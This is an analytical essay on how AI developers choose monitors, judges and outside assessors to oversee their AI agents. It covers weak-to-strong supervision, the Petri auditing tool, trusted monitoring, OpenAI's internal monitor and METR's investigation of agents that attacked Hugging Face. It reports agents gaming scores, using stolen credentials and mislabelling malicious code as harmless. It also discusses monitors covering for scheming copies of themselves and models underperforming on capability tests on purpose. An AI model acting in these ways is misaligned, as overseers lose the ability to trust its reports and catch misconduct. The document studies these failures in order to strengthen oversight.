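In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to do this. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion from a later generation. Two human researchers had already spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, the Claude agents recovered 97% for about $18,000.

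Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on new maths tasks and 47% on coding tasks. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea with a simple scoring method.

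Some of the agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Another, which had to get the student to predict whether some code was correct, ran the code against tests to get the answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It could do so partly because the task had correct answers and a score that the agents could not change. An overseer of more open-ended work would lack these checks.

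Even a method that always recovered the whole gap would be weak evidence for using a weak observer, because the student's own knowledge can make up for some of the teacher's mistakes. If an observer passes a bad run, the target's greater ability does not correct the verdict.

### Petri's auditor, target and judge

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how models behave. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026. Meridian Labs now develops the tool with AISI's Red Team, according to its *Inspect Petri*.

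In Petri, the "auditor" is a tester. A person writes an instruction, such as "See if the target can infer its cutoff date", and the auditor model builds a situation around it. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, invent tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the record. The judge is the closest match to the company's external auditor, but it can score only the behaviour that the tester provoked.

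Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to choose a target that suits their research question and to use strong models as the auditor and judge. A weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. The judge should be the strongest model available, because it scores a whole transcript on dozens of dimensions in one pass, and noise in a weaker judge's scores can hide real differences between targets. The judge also needs a context window large enough to include every branch of the conversation that the auditor abandoned.

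The auditor usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the conversation at every turn, while the judge reads the finished record once. In Meridian Labs' sample configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the auditor at low reasoning effort and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge at high effort. The same reasoning favours a strong model as the company's external auditor, which also reads each run only once. Meridian Labs' advice is practical, though, and comes without measurements. A monitor that answers one narrow question may need less ability than a judge that scores dozens of qualities.

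Meridian Labs advises choosing a judge for its strength and doesn't take model family into account. One of its sample scripts tests three OpenAI models and three Claude models with the same Sonnet auditor and Opus judge. The judge, Opus 4.6, is also one of the six targets, so it judges itself.

To cope with imperfect judges, Meridian Labs recommends comparing scores between runs and paying less attention to the scores themselves. This works if the judge is equally lenient to every model, because the error then cancels out. If the judge gives an extra point only to Claude models, the difference between Claude and OpenAI models will be off by one point. A user can check for this by repeating the tests with a judge from another developer.

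### Small audit agents

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes using small monitors. Before a task begins, the operator writes a structured file listing the agent's goal, the actions it must not take and the conditions that call for extra checks. Each time the agent uses a tool, separate software signs a receipt. The receipt records the tool, the time and a hash of the input and result, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered either one.

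Several audit agents then compare the receipts and the agent's outputs with the file. They combine fixed rules, a small classifier and a check on whether the agent's explanations fit its goal. If their joint score falls below a threshold, the system can ask the agent to justify its action, block its tools or pause it.

Gupta makes the audit agents simpler and more constrained than the main model so that they are easier to interpret and harder to manipulate. The resistance to manipulation probably comes more from the constraints than from the size. A rule that forbids a tool applies no matter what excuse the agent gives, but a small language model that reads the excuse may approve the action. A company could also constrain a strong monitor, for example by giving it no tools and letting it return only a score.

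Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, using agents of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, it detected a violation in 11.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log-monitoring system. Removing the audit agents slowed detection by 9.8 seconds and removing the signed receipts slowed it by 13.4 seconds, so the quality of the records mattered at least as much as the monitors that read them.

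These results are a poor guide to choosing a monitor. Gupta measures how quickly the system detects violations but not what share it misses, and does not compare small audit agents with larger ones. Some of the figures also conflict. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the table. The cut in detection time compared with log monitoring is 12.4% in the text but about 45% when calculated from the times in the table.

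### The argument from trust

The best practical argument for using a weak observer is the risk of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working towards others. A scheming monitor could deliberately pass a scheming target's bad runs, but to avoid getting caught it would have to recognise which runs to protect and invent convincing reasons for passing them. A developer may be fairly sure that a weaker model cannot do this, and much less sure about its strongest one.

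This idea, called trusted monitoring, comes from AI control, a field that looks for ways to use models safely even if they are working against their developers. In an early experiment that Redwood Research published in 2023, GPT-3.5 monitored code written by GPT-4.

A simple formula shows what the developer is trading. Let d be a monitor's detection rate when it reports honestly, and c the chance that it covers for the target:

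detection = (1 − c) × d

Suppose a weaker model catches 70% of bad runs and would never cover for the target, while a stronger model catches 90% when it is honest. The stronger model is the better monitor unless the chance that it covers for the target is above about 22%. At that level, it would catch 0.78 × 90%, or about 70%, of bad runs, the same as the weaker model.

The value of c depends on the kind of misconduct. If a coding agent cheats on a test because it is too eager to finish, a monitor has little reason to cover for it, so c should be close to zero. If the agent is scheming, a monitor with the same weights may well be scheming too, and c could be high. The developer therefore needs to know how likely the monitor is to cover for a scheming target, because an average over all runs would make a copy of the target look like a safer monitor than it is.

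However, a scheming target would also hide its work better, making it harder for the weaker monitor to catch. If the weaker model catches only 40% of these runs and the stronger one catches 70% when honest, the stronger one is better unless c exceeds 43%. No known study has measured c for a pair of models that a company uses, so we can't yet tell from this argument which monitor is better against a schemer.

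A model that is unable to scheme can also be unreliable. In METR's tests, o4-mini missed the cheating in the run with the slowed clock, which could have happened without any dishonesty. A developer who trusts a weak model's motives still has to measure how many bad runs it misses.

A weak monitor can still inherit traits from the target. For example, it can treat a certain shortcut as acceptable without having any skill in deception. The argument for trusting a weak model because it is unable to scheme doesn't require that model to come from the target's family. An older or smaller model from another developer could be just as unable to scheme and would share less of the target's training.

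If a developer keeps its old monitor as targets become more capable, the capability gap between monitor and target grows. If it switches to a newer monitor, it needs new evidence that this model cannot scheme. That evidence becomes harder to obtain as models improve, partly because a capable model might deliberately do badly on the test. A developer can therefore be most confident about the models that are least able to follow the target's work.

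### OpenAI's strong monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI instead used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, as the main monitor for its internal coding agents, running it at maximum reasoning effort. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

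A scheming model might not report another copy of itself. One of the OpenAI researchers working on the system acknowledged that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it, but still thought that, on balance, the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now. One reason was that the misconduct the team was seeing was mostly an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it. The team had found no evidence of scheming.

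In terms of the formula, OpenAI judged that c was low and chose the monitor with the highest d. This is reasonable for agents that are too eager to finish. But much of the evidence that agents were not scheming came from the monitor, and a monitor that hid scheming would have produced the same evidence. Employees' reports were only a partial check.

OpenAI also used several monitors on every run, including older models. An older model is less likely to be able to scheme, and its training differs more from the target's, so it gives some protection if the main monitor fails. It may still share faults with newer models from the same developer. Older models can also be more expensive, as GPT-4 cost far more per token than GPT-5. By October, OpenAI was also using activation probes and automated investigators in a layered system.

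OpenAI's practice supports using a strong model from the same developer as the main monitor, with weaker ones as extra checks. It does not show that this arrangement is best, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of how many bad runs each monitor caught alone.

### An outside institution with an inside model

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a case in which an independent institution read the evidence with a model that was not independent. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

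The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the analysis often managed large groups of other agents and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand. METR thinks the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

The reader was closely related to the agents it was reviewing. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases, the reader was therefore reviewing a copy of itself.

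METR gives three reasons for caution:

- **Errors.** One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR did not notice some of the errors for some time.
- **Bias.** Because GPT-5.6 Sol so often adopted the reviewed agent's perspective, METR worries that its summaries were too charitable, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.
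- **Deception.** The same model had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity during the incident. METR found no case of it lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed.

In one example of bias, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the behaviour. Its account was less accurate than the first. It suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

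The case cannot show that the errors came from the models being related, because METR relied on one model and had no verdict from an unrelated one for comparison. METR found that better prompts helped somewhat, and thinks they could have reduced many of the problems further. It also believes that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

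METR had practical reasons to use OpenAI's model. OpenAI gave it free computing credits and, as Hall and Thompson report, raised its limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million. METR would also have needed permission to show OpenAI's unpublished chains of thought to another developer's model. An institution that works inside a company may be able to use only its host's models on the most sensitive evidence.

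The evidence had limits too. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained false records of some of the agents' actions, although all the cases it found were small and easy to spot. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not question the research model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. A stronger or less closely related reader would not have fixed either problem.

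METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits, but it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, though its account shows that an institution can be financially independent of a company and still depend on its cooperation.

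### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues compare them to inspectors who work on site in banks and nuclear plants. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, including whether its monitors cover every place it uses its models, and an outsider with access only to the model cannot check these.

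METR did the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot was small, but it is direct evidence that an outsider can improve a developer's monitors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a larger arrangement with METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

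The terms differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describe METR's access and right to publish. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and host | Access | Length | Publication |
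|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and internal tools | Ongoing | Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, within agreed limits | Four months | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, and selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

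OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce itself points out that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and must also approve the people Transluce sends. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

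### What assessors can check about monitors

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine whether a developer's monitors cover the agents' important activity, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people escalate and review the flags properly. Tests on stored transcripts measure only the second. If the monitors receive 95% of bad runs and flag 80% of those, and staff deal properly with 90% of those flags, the company deals properly with about 68% of bad runs (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). An outsider who received only the monitors' test results would see the 80% figure.

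An assessor could check coverage by comparing the list of runs the monitor received with the company's records of every agent it started, and could check detection by adding known bad runs to the monitor's queue. The response to alarms is harder to judge from outside, because the assessor has to follow individual alarms and ask staff what they did about each one.

Apollo Research will use its OpenAI pilot to study the related question of whether a monitor could detect reasoning that matters for subverting alignment or control. It will also examine whether models attempt subversion when OpenAI uses them internally. Transluce's pilot bears less directly on monitors. Transluce will work from transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs to assess the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

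An assessor with enough access could also find out how closely a monitor is related to its target. The developer's records may show whether the two models share a base, whether the monitor was trained on the target's output, and what training data they share. None of the three organisations has announced plans to examine this, but doing so would help a developer judge whether a second monitor provides an independent check.

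### What the public learns

The right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example, although it assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than how well its monitors work. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

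METR had the right to disclose these redactions and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes it the evidence outside readers would most like to see.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more for monitoring. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. If Transluce found a similar problem, it could describe the problem in the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not in the public report.

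Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. Assessors would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control what the reports say. Developers could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and assessors would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board and, if that failed, to a government body. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. The pilots meet some of these conditions, especially openness about redactions, but assessors who visit for six weeks or four months cannot keep track of monitors that the developer keeps changing.

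Assessors need a way to read the evidence as well as access to it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Six people with full access to a company's transcripts will still need AI to read most of them. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. An assessor that has to rely on its host's model can first have people judge a random sample of the transcripts, then count how often the model's verdicts differ from theirs.
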